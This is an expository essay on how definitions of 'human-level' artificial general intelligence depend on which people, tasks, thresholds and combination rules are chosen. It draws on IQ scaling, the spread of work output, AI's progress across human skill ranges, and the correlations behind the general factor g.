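# Must a general intelligence outperform the average human? Human ability distributions and the meaning of human-level AI

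## What "general intelligence" and "human level" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and carry out a wide range of cognitive tasks, as people can, whereas most software handles only one kind. Writers often say that a system counts as AGI once it reaches "human level". But people differ greatly in what they know and in how well they do almost anything, so the comparison is incomplete unless it specifies which people and which tasks.

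An old forecast shows the trouble. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) includes the line in a study of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Read "a man" as shorthand for humanity, and the work includes heart surgery, interpreting between Finnish and Japanese, landing an airliner in a crosswind and proving new theorems. For each of these there is somebody who can do it. Nobody can do them all. A definition of general intelligence built on that reading excludes every human being who has ever lived, which is awkward, because human beings are the standard example of general intelligence. Read "a man" as one particular man, and the requirement becomes easy or hard depending on whom one picks. (Simon himself probably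 meant something more modest. Muehlhauser points out that he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including manual work on rough ground and face-to-face services.)

Two standards for AGI correspond to these readings. The best-human standard requires a system to match the best humans at each task. The typical-person standard requires it to match an ordinary adult across the range of human cognitive tasks. The gap between them is large enough that AI could meet one years before the other. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*) that AI had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions but still lacked essential faculties by others.

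### A capacity and a ranking

Part of the confusion comes from the words "general intelligence", which have two quite different uses.

"General intelligence" can mean the capacity to learn and carry out a wide range of cognitive tasks, which nearly every adult has. An ordinary person can pick up a card game from a friend's explanation, follow a recipe, plan a train journey with two changes, and guess why a colleague is in a bad mood. They can also learn tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A chess program can do none of this, however well it plays. Musser treats breadth and level of performance as separate dimensions, describing pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as barely articulate but general.

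Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for something that varies between people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single factor, the general factor or *g*, to explain this. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a critical study of AGI definitions, describes *g* as a hidden factor that expresses the variance a set of mental tests share. Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person, so *g* exists only where people differ. Whether *g* is a real cause inside the head has long been disputed. The paper recounts the objection that factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, cannot rule out other causal explanations of the same scores, and notes that one can fall back on treating *g* as shorthand for the pattern. On either view,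 *g* describes differences between people.

Ranking test-takers cannot settle which of them have general intelligence. If a hundred pocket calculators of uneven quality were tested on addition, long division and square roots, their scores would rise and fall together, because a calculator that drops digits would do so on every test. A statistician could extract a strong general factor (*g*) from the results and identify the calculator that ranks highest on it, but that calculator would still do nothing but arithmetic. A hundred people with identical minds would all score the same, so there would be no *g* to find among them, yet each of them could learn to cook, drive and keep accounts. Someone also has to come last in any ranking of ordinary adults, and that person normally speaks a language fluently, runs a household and learns new things every week.

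Early AI researchers made a similar mistake with chess. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck, who recalled a belief in the 1950s and 1960s that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. They added that, in hindsight, somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Chess programs later beat the best human players without gaining any other ability.

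### Six people and two tests

Claims about human level rely on a few statistical terms. Invented scores for six people on a vocabulary test and a number test are enough to explain them.

| | Vocabulary | z-score | Numbers | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | +2.0 | 44 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 65 | +0.5 | 52 | +1.5 |
| Chloe | 55 | −0.5 | 28 | −1.5 |
| Dev | 55 | −0.5 | 40 | 0.0 |
| Elif | 55 | −0.5 | 44 | +0.5 |
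| Faye | 50 | −1.0 | 32 | −1.0 |

The six vocabulary test scores total 360, so the average is 60. The median is 55, halfway between the third and fourth scores when they are put in order. Ana's 80 raises the average but not the median, and as a result four of the six people are below average. A machine that scored 58 would beat most of the group and still be below average, so a machine can be better than most humans without being better than the average human.

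The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For vocabulary, the squared distances average 100, so the standard deviation is 10. For numbers, the average score is 40 and the standard deviation is 8. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average, which allows comparison between tests with different scales. Ben scored 65 in vocabulary and 52 in numbers, but his z-scores are +0.5 and +1.5, so numbers are his stronger side. Together, his two z-scores form a small ability profile, meaning one person's or one system's scores across several abilities.

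A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that a score exceeds, where the comparison group is the people whose scores define "human level" on the task. A machine that scores 70 in vocabulary exceeds five of the six people, which puts it at the 83rd percentile, with a z-score of +1.0. With only six people, the percentile moves in jumps of about 17 points, and identifying a 99th percentile requires testing at least a hundred people.

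In large groups, scores on many tests cluster around the middle and thin out evenly on both sides, forming a bell shape called the normal curve. When scores follow this curve, the average equals the median and z-scores convert directly into percentiles. A z-score of 0 is the 50th percentile, +1 is about the 84th, +2 is about the 98th, and +2.3 is about the 99th. This conversion fails for lopsided scores such as the six vocabulary results, where the average score is higher than two thirds of the group's scores.

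Correlation measures how far two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is the average of the products of each person's two z-scores, which for these six people is about 0.54. Ana and Ben are above average on both tests, and Chloe and Faye are below average on both. A positive correlation is only a tendency, and Elif is an exception, weak in vocabulary and fairly good with numbers. When people take a dozen mental tests, the correlations between the tests are generally all positive. The factor that summarises these correlations is called *g*, and IQ scores, which show a person's standing relative to other people, are the familiar attempt to measure it.

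If a good teacher raised all six people's scores by 20 points on both tests, they would all be more capable. But their z-scores and percentiles within the group would not change, and neither would the correlation between the tests. A machine whose scores stayed the same would fall to a lower percentile without losing any ability.

### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper is mostly about self-replicating molecular factories, and it treats advanced AI as a second technology that could automate military production and set off an unstable arms race. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general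 knowledge, and could serve in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. Different trained people do these jobs, and the average person does none of them, so the definition implies a comparison with whoever would otherwise do each job.

The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* as too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The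 book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), presented the phrase as a name for a body of work that had lacked one. Its definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, does not mention humans. It covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can learn to solve problems unknown at the time of their creation.

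The name, however, brought in the ranking sense. Goertzel lists the connection with the *g* factor among the strong points of "AGI", and in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)* he says that *g* was part of the reasoning behind the proposal. So the founders of the field took their label partly from the study of differences between people and attached it to a definition about breadth. Goertzel was uneasy about the word "general" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so none will be totally general. He also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

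The average person does appear in a much earlier and more famous forecast. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a November 1970 *Life* magazine report on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky the prediction that within three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and months later it would reach genius level.

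Minsky vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print, according to a history of AI by Daniel Crevier that Muehlhauser cites. Muehlhauser also cites a later interview in which Minsky called it "made up". Darrach's article was unreliable in other ways too. It misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The sentence is best attributed to Darrach, but it is still an early and clear example of the typical-person standard, in which the machine reaches the level of the average human and then passes it.

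### Four choices in every claim

A claim that a system is at human level depends on four choices: which people to compare it with, which tasks to count, how high a score is enough, and how to combine scores on different tasks into one verdict (the combination rule).

Suppose a machine takes the two invented tests and scores 70 in vocabulary and 36 in numbers. Whether it is at human level depends on which tests count, whom it is compared with, what score is required, and how the results are combined. If only vocabulary counts, it beats five of the six people. If the comparison group is only Ana and Ben, perhaps because they are the two with degrees, it falls below their vocabulary average of 72.5. If it must match the group's best vocabulary score, 80, it falls ten points short. If both tests count and the group is all six people, its z-scores are +1.0 and −0.5, which average +0.25, so it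 is above the human average overall. But if it must beat the median on every test, it fails, because the median in numbers is 42.

Published definitions differ on the same four points, and some do not specify all of them. OpenAI's charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| Source of the wording | Which people | Which tasks | How high a score | How scores combine |
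|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | whoever would otherwise do the job | operations that need human intelligence | good enough to use | "essentially any" phase |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | nobody | varied complex problems, including new ones | able to solve them | open |
| Darrach, attributed to Minsky | the average human | everyday activities, from Shakespeare to car repair | equal to the average | open |
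| OpenAI's charter | "humans" | economically valuable work | better than humans | most tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | adults with at least upper secondary schooling | ten cognitive faculties | the median or the 99th percentile | all ten required |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such choices depend on judgments about what is worth building and for whom, and that people with different values can reasonably choose differently. For example, they argue that the charter treats other kinds of work as less important by tying its definition to economically valuable work. The choice of comparison group and combination rule also depends on values, since test data cannot determine whether a machine should be compared with a typical adult or a specialist.

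Of the five, Burnell and colleagues set out their choices in the most detail. Their ten faculties include perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and they propose to test people and machines on the same tasks under the same conditions. They describe two high profiles, one above the median on every faculty and one at the 99th percentile on every faculty. A system could reach the first and remain far from the second. They argue that all ten faculties should count because a system with a significant weakness in even one would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

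## How far apart people are in ability

IQ scores contain very little information about the size of the difference in ability between an ordinary person and an exceptional one, because of how test publishers build the scale.

### How publishers make an IQ score

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first formal intelligence test, a set of thirty tasks for children, in 1905. A 1908 revision gave each child a mental level by comparison with only 200 other children, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, a review of the field. Psychologists later calculated an intelligence quotient (IQ) by dividing this level, expressed as a mental age, by the child's real age and multiplying by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This ratio makes no sense for adults, since a typical sixty-year-old does not solve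 twice as many problems as a typical thirty-year-old. The main tests now rank people instead, though Silverman, a specialist in giftedness, still recommends ratio methods for finding exceptionally gifted children.

Suppose that Nadia, aged 32, answers 41 of the 60 questions on a test correctly. This raw score means little on its own, since the publisher could have written easier or harder questions. Before selling the test, the publisher gave it to a standardisation sample, usually a few thousand people who resemble the population in age, sex, schooling and region, and sorted the results by age group. Nadia scored higher than 84% of the people in her age group in that sample. The publisher looks up that percentile on the normal curve, which gives a z-score of +1. It then multiplies the z-score by 15 and adds 100, so Nadia's IQ is 115.

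Omar, who is 75, also gets 41 answers right. That is a higher score than 90% of people in his age group get, which corresponds to a z-score of about 1.28 and an IQ of 119. Most real tests have several subtests, and publishers convert each subtest result to an age-adjusted score before adding them up and converting the total.

The average IQ of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a medical review that pooled results from different tests, lists a standard deviation of 15 for the Wechsler tests but 16 for the Stanford–Binet and the Culture Fair test. The same rank, two standard deviations above average, is therefore 130 on the Wechsler tests and 132 on the other two.

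Because the conversion goes through ranks, IQ scores come out bell-shaped even when the raw scores are lopsided, so a bell curve of IQ scores is not evidence that mental ability itself follows one. The conversion also discards the size of the gaps between raw scores. Moving from IQ 100 to 115 might take eleven more correct answers, and moving from 115 to 130 only three. This loss hardly matters for comparing people, which Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, call the primary purpose of a psychological test.

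IQ scores can't show that one person is twice as intelligent as another, because the IQ scale has no true zero. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but on a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which has no true zero either, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. An IQ of 0 would be the point 6.67 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence. On a normal curve, about one person in 75 billion would fall below it.

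An IQ of 145 or higher should occur in about one in 740 people, and an IQ of 160 or higher in about one in 30,000. A sample of a few thousand people contains a handful who reach 145 and probably nobody who reaches 160, so test publishers have to extrapolate the highest scores.

The average also moves over time. Publishers release new editions of IQ tests every decade or two and set the average score of a fresh sample to 100. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn found that people who took both an old and a newer edition usually scored higher on the old one, because its sample had performed less well. By Flynn's estimate, Americans gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. Researchers found similar gains in many other countries, and the pattern became known as the Flynn effect. In some countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores have since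 levelled off or fallen.

The average American of 1932 had an IQ of about 86 by the norms of 1978. Few people believe the adults of 1932 were that dull. Scores rose a lot on abstract puzzles but only a little on vocabulary and arithmetic, which suggests that schooling and work had changed particular skills. Whatever the explanation, an IQ of 100 refers to the average of one country's sample in one decade.

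### Measures with a natural zero

Some measures of performance have a true zero. For example, someone who sorts sixty cards a minute is twice as fast as someone who sorts thirty, whatever unit of speed is used.

David Wechsler, the psychologist who later created the Wechsler tests, collected figures of this kind in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He used some ninety studies, each with between 200 and nearly 100,000 people, and calculated the ratio between the 999th and the 2nd person in every thousand. He left out the 1st and the 1,000th because they were too erratic, and avoided the standard deviation because very little of his data followed a normal curve. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for card sorting and 3.81 for a hard learning task. The ratios were small but grew with the complexity of the ability. Wechsler concluded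 that people differ less than we usually think. He also held that a genius has only slightly more capacity than an able person, but that this slight difference leads to far greater achievement.

His figure of 2.30 for IQ is the weakest on the list. The modern scale is defined so that the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score about 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6, regardless of how much they differ in ability.

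The psychologist William Stephenson admired the book but objected in a review that the ratios depend on the test. On an intelligence test in University College London's entrance examination, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8, though everyone who took it was hoping to go to university. Candidates had limited time for each question, so the weakest rarely finished one while the strongest answered hundreds. Stephenson thought that a longer test would widen the gap further, and that the result depends entirely on the unit chosen.

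Wechsler was right about the unit. If a thousand adults add 2 and 3, nearly all of them get it right and the ratio is 1. On a very hard test, the ratio can be impossible to calculate because the lowest score is zero. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100, according to *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI progress. So Wechsler's small ratios hold for the tasks he collected, but they do not establish how far apart people are in general.

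### How much output differs at work

Units of work output are less arbitrary than test questions because somebody pays for them. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) pooled studies of how much individual employees produced. They corrected for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for hiring, which makes them look more alike because the weakest applicants are turned away. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex ones, and it was considerably larger in sales.

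Schmidt and Hunter (1998) report in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* that a worker at the 84th percentile, one standard deviation above average, produces 19% more than the average worker in an unskilled or semi-skilled job, 32% more in a skilled job and 48% more in a managerial or professional one. If workers at the 16th percentile fall short by the same amount, the better worker produces about 1.5 times as much as the weaker one in simple jobs, 1.9 times as much in skilled jobs and 2.8 times as much in professional ones. By comparison, the standard deviation of American men's height is only about 4% of the average, according to Daniel and Todd's review of this literature, *How much does performance differ between people*.

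These percentages describe the broad middle of a workforce. They are a poor guide to the extreme top unless output follows a normal curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance instead follows a Pareto distribution, or power law, where extreme cases are much more common. Wealth is the usual example, with a rule of thumb that 20% of people own 80% of it.

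O'Boyle and Aguinis ran five studies covering 198 samples and 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields. For each field, they took the five journals with the highest impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) and counted how many articles each author had published there between January 2000 and June 2009. A Pareto curve fitted these counts better than a normal curve in all 54 fields, with an average misfit of about 24,000 against 44 trillion for the normal curve. They left out supervisors' ratings because companies often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a normal curve.

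Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that much of this skew comes from how performance is measured. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it. Among other things, it should cover the full range of performers, refer to a fixed period and compare people in similar jobs. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they showed that measures that broke these conditions tended to produce skewed distributions, while measures that came closer to meeting them produced normal ones.

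The study of researchers breaks one condition because it includes only those with at least one article in a top journal, which leaves out everybody who tried and failed. Men's heights are close to normally distributed, but a sample of only men over six feet three would also have most people near the bottom of its range and a few far above. This selection weakens the claim about the shape of the whole curve, but the most productive people are still far ahead of the rest.

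Daniel and Todd give little weight to this dispute, partly because they doubt the statistical methods behind it. They prefer to ask how heavy the tail is in each case, and their answers vary enormously from one case to another.

| Group and measure | Share of the total from the top 1% | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for simple jobs such as mail carrier, by output | 3.0% | 1.4 |
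| Applicants for medium-complexity jobs such as cook, by output | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| Scientists with long careers, by papers written | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Scientists with long careers, by citations | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Authors with at least six weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, by weeks on the list | 46% | 26 |

These figures come from fitted curves, and some groups are more selective than others. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the difference between cooks and bestselling authors is large.

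An author who spends 26 times as long on the bestseller list as another need not be 26 times as good at writing, because millions of people can buy the same novel. A cook, by contrast, can feed only a limited number of customers in an evening. Daniel and Todd also describe a model of scientific careers by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, which treats a paper's citations as the product of the scientist's ability and luck. In the model, ability stays the same throughout a career and luck varies from paper to paper. At the 99th percentile, the ability factor is 2.9 times the median, but total career citations are 7.5 times the median, because ability multiplies with the number of papers and with luck. If a project has five stages whose results multiply, someone who is 20% better than a colleague at each stage ends up 2.5 times as productive. This supports Wechsler's suggestion that small differences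 in capacity can produce large differences in achievement, although the ability factor is itself an estimate from citations.

### Is the human range narrow or wide?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he considers relevant to AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, and the line continues far to the right.

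The essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the reasons for placing people so close together. Mice and chimpanzees differ greatly in neuron count and brain structure, and it took evolution a great deal of work to get from one to the other. The difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial by the same measures. If building a machine resembles evolving a brain, an AI that reaches the level of the least intelligent person should pass Einstein soon afterwards.

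AI Impacts argues that human ability varies widely. William Shockley reported in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In most tasks, people range from complete inability to world-champion level. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. AI Impacts grants that it is unclear how much of the variation in mental work comes from general ability and how much from learning or other skills.

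The similarity of human brains also doesn't show that the range of ability is narrow. AI Impacts points out that every generation acquires new harmful mutations, so people would vary in ability even if the human brain were extremely hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse but doesn't show how to make it better. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a living person's, despite the large difference in ability.

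Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Yudkowsky's scale measures the effort of building a mind, while most of AI Impacts' examples measure what people achieve. Two people can be close on the first measure and far apart on the second. But the two views predict different lengths of time for AI to get from weak human performance to the best, and for several skills we know how long it took.

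### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, and then took about 49 years to become superhuman. Chess players are ranked by Elo rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. If the formula held over that distance, the record holder would score about 160,000 times as much as the beginner. Home computer programs rose from 1,631 in 1984 to beyond the best humans by 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses Swedish Chess Computer Association ratings.

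AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates beginner-level play to before 1987, at most 19 years after the first attempt, and superhuman play to 2017. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and about forty years later, in 1994, a program beat the second-highest-rated player ever. In chess and Go, machines spent longer inside the human range than below it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's scale suggests.

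Machines progressed faster in other skills. By AI Impacts' count (2020), they took three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they went from the level of weaker champions to beating the world champion in two or three years, finishing in 2011, although AI Impacts guesses that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

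Mathematics is the most striking recent case. In 2021 the best language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong. In July 2025 two systems built on language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In 2026 AI solved a number theory problem from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which specialists had already done a good deal of work, and later that year AI proved conjectures that experts had been unable to settle for decades. The path from primary school to research took about five years. (Calculators had beaten everyone at arithmetic long before, so the five years apply to problems written in ordinary language.)

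This fits Yudkowsky's picture much better than chess does, since for decades programs could solve school word problems only if the wording was tightly restricted. But the time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it improves as well as how wide the range is, and developers put far more money and computing power into language models than anyone had put into chess programs. A faster crossing therefore does not prove that the range is narrow. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the range is wide enough for a machine to spend years inside it, and that the number of years depends heavily on the skill and the effort put into it.

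The wider the range of human ability, the less precise a claim of "human level" is. A machine that produces 20% more than the median worker would beat about 85% of applicants in simple jobs and about 73% in medium-complexity jobs. To beat 99% of them, it must produce 1.4 times as much as the median worker in simple jobs and 1.7 times as much in medium-complexity ones, so in these jobs it matters only modestly which human is meant. Beating 99% of scientists with long careers takes 7.5 times the median number of citations, and beating 99% of bestselling novelists takes 26 times the median number of weeks on the list. A machine could match the median novelist in that group and still be very far from matching the best. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to world champion level, and throughout that time they could beat some human players and lost to others.

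## Why almost nobody is above average at everything

Chess ratings, card-sorting speeds and citation counts each measure one skill. General intelligence covers many, and someone who is strong in one may be ordinary in another. How many people are above average at all of them depends on how strongly the skills are correlated, so it can't be worked out from the distribution of each skill alone.

### How closely mental abilities go together

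Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on mental tests correlate positively, and later studies have repeatedly found the same, even between tests that look quite different. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who said they had found no general factor (*g*). Test scores correlated positively in all of them, and *g* accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more.

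The pattern also holds outside rich Western countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, gathered 97 samples totaling 52,340 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the samples, and in 23 of the other 26 a single factor appeared above several narrower ones. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, with considerable variation between samples. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took eleven tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

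The share of variance in test scores that *g* explains depends partly on the statistical method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* analysed four tests in about 27,000 people. A factor model attributed 40% of the variance to *g*, while principal component analysis, a simpler technique, gave 55%. The first principal component is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, so it includes some variance specific to each test as well as what the tests share. If four tests all correlated at 0.4, it would capture (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4, or 55%, and even with four unrelated tests it would capture 25%. The 40% figure is therefore the better guide to how closely the abilities are related.

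Even if *g* explains 40% of the variance in test scores, there is a lot of room for individual strengths and weaknesses. Knowing a woman's *g* exactly would reduce the typical error in predicting her score on one test by less than a quarter, compared with guessing the average. Variance is in squared units, so the unexplained 60% corresponds to √0.6, or 77%, of the original standard deviation.

Single tests are noisy and rather specific. Psychologists also group them into broad abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning and verbal knowledge, which correlate more strongly with one another than single tests do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the method of estimation.

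Nobody knows why the correlations are positive. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without any general factor. If every test draws on a large number of small mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, so their scores will be positively correlated. Deary and colleagues regard *g* as a well-replicated statistical finding whose meaning is still unknown. The calculations below need only the correlations, so they hold whatever the explanation.

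### A model with one general factor

The simplest way to describe abilities that correlate is to split each one into a shared part and a part of its own:

zᵢ = √ρ · *g* + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

Here zᵢ is a person's z-score on ability *i*, *g* is their z-score on the general factor, and eᵢ is a z-score for whatever is specific to that ability. Deary and colleagues list the reasons why someone does well on a test: being generally intelligent, being good at that type of test, having the specific skills it needs, and having a good day. All but the first belong in eᵢ. The model assumes that eᵢ is unrelated to *g* and to the eᵢ of every other ability.

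The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the shared part. The square roots give zᵢ a variance of 1, as a z-score requires, because the variance of a sum of unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, and ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Two different abilities have only the *g* term in common, so the correlation between them is ρ. The share of each ability's variance that *g* explains is also ρ. A battery of tests in which *g* explains 40% of the variance corresponds to ρ = 0.4, and Bryan and Mayer's correlations between broad abilities correspond to values from about 0.5 to 0.65.

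Suppose Marta's *g* is +1, the 84th percentile, and ρ is 0.5. Both weights are then 0.71, so her z-score on any ability is 0.71 plus 0.71 times her eᵢ for that ability. Her eᵢ for languages is +0.8, which gives a z-score of about +1.3, the 90th percentile. Her eᵢ for spatial reasoning is −1.3, which gives a z-score of about −0.2, below the median even though her *g* is well above average.

The model also assumes that each eᵢ follows a normal curve. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* provides some support for this. It examined how 327 healthy adults' scores on 30 measures spread around each person's own average. None had an abnormally lopsided spread, and at most 5% had one that was sharply peaked or had unusually long tails.

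### The chance of being above the median on all of them

If abilities were unrelated, being above the median on each would be like getting heads on a coin toss. The chance of being above the median on all *k* abilities would be 1/2ᵏ, which for ten abilities is 1 in 1,024.

Correlation raises the chance considerably, and at ρ = 0.5 the chance can be calculated exactly by hand. The two weights in the formula are then equal, so zᵢ is above zero, and hence above the median, whenever *g* + eᵢ is above zero, which means eᵢ is greater than −*g*. A person is above the median on all ten abilities only if −*g* is smaller than all ten of their eᵢ values, making it the smallest of the eleven numbers.

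The normal curve is symmetrical, so −*g* has the same distribution as *g*, which has the same distribution as each eᵢ. This makes −*g* and the ten eᵢ eleven independent draws from one distribution, each equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −*g* is the smallest is therefore 1 in 11. For *k* abilities it is 1/(*k* + 1), so for a hundred abilities it is 1 in 101. If the hundred abilities were unrelated, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰, far smaller than the chance of picking one particular person at random from all the humans who have ever lived.

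The same argument gives the rest of the distribution. Since −*g* is equally likely to fall in any position among the eleven numbers, a person is equally likely to be above the median on none of the ten abilities, on one, on two, and so on up to all ten. One person in eleven is above the median on everything and one in eleven is below it on everything. The other nine have a mixture. With only two abilities the formula gives 1 in 3, which is also what happens among the six invented test-takers from earlier: Ana and Ben are above the median in both vocabulary and numbers, and the other four are not. (The correlation there was 0.54, but with six people the exact match is luck.)

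For other values of ρ, the chance has to come from numerical integration. With ten abilities, it depends on ρ as follows.

| Correlation between abilities (ρ) | Share of people above the median on all ten | About one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 27 |
| 0.4 | 6.1% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 0.6 | 12.8% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |

Only if abilities were perfectly correlated would half the population pass, and then testing ten abilities would be the same as testing one.

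People who are above the median on all ten abilities have an average *g* of about +1.59, which is at about the 94th percentile. This is because −*g* must be the smallest of eleven draws for them to pass, so their *g* is distributed like the largest of eleven. Marta, at the 84th percentile of *g*, has an 18% chance of passing, while someone with a *g* of +2, at the 98th percentile, has a 79% chance. Someone whose *g* is exactly average has the same chance of passing as of getting ten heads in ten coin tosses.

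The model gives every pair of abilities the same correlation, but Deary and colleagues point out that tests of similar content, such as two memory tests, correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. If a list of ten abilities includes several near-duplicates, it behaves like a shorter list, so more people pass it. Fewer people pass when one of the abilities is only weakly correlated with the others.

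Average speed, memory and abstract reasoning also decline from young adulthood into old age, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up fairly well. If the comparison group is all adults, many seventy-year-olds will be above the median in vocabulary and below it in speed. Measurement error also means that somewhat fewer people score above the median on everything, because a bad day can push somebody below the median on an ability they are quite good at.

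The correlations describe people, not AI systems. Gignac and Szodorai define AGI by analogy with *g*, as a reflection of the shared variance in artificial systems' performances. Whether AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others has to be tested on those systems and can't be inferred from the human figure of ρ = 0.5.

When qualities are less closely related, fewer people are above average on all of them. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac looked at three qualities that employers want: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. In published estimates, conscientiousness and emotional stability have a correlation of 0.42, and intelligence is almost unrelated to either. He simulated 20 million people with these correlations and counted those who exceeded various thresholds on all three qualities.

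| Threshold on all three traits | Share of simulated people |
|---|---|
| At or above average | about 16% |
| At least one standard deviation above | 0.94% |
| At least two above | 0.0085% |
| At least three above | one person in 20 million |

If the three traits were unrelated, the share in the first row would be 12.5%, so the correlations raise it only slightly. Gignac concludes that recruiters overestimate how many such people exist, and that even people moderately above average on all three traits are rarer than recruiters realise. He also notes that adding more traits would shrink all of these shares.

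### Being fairly good at everything is very good overall

The reverse effect surprises people just as much. If Tomasz is at the 90th percentile on each of ten abilities, he is above the 90th percentile overall.

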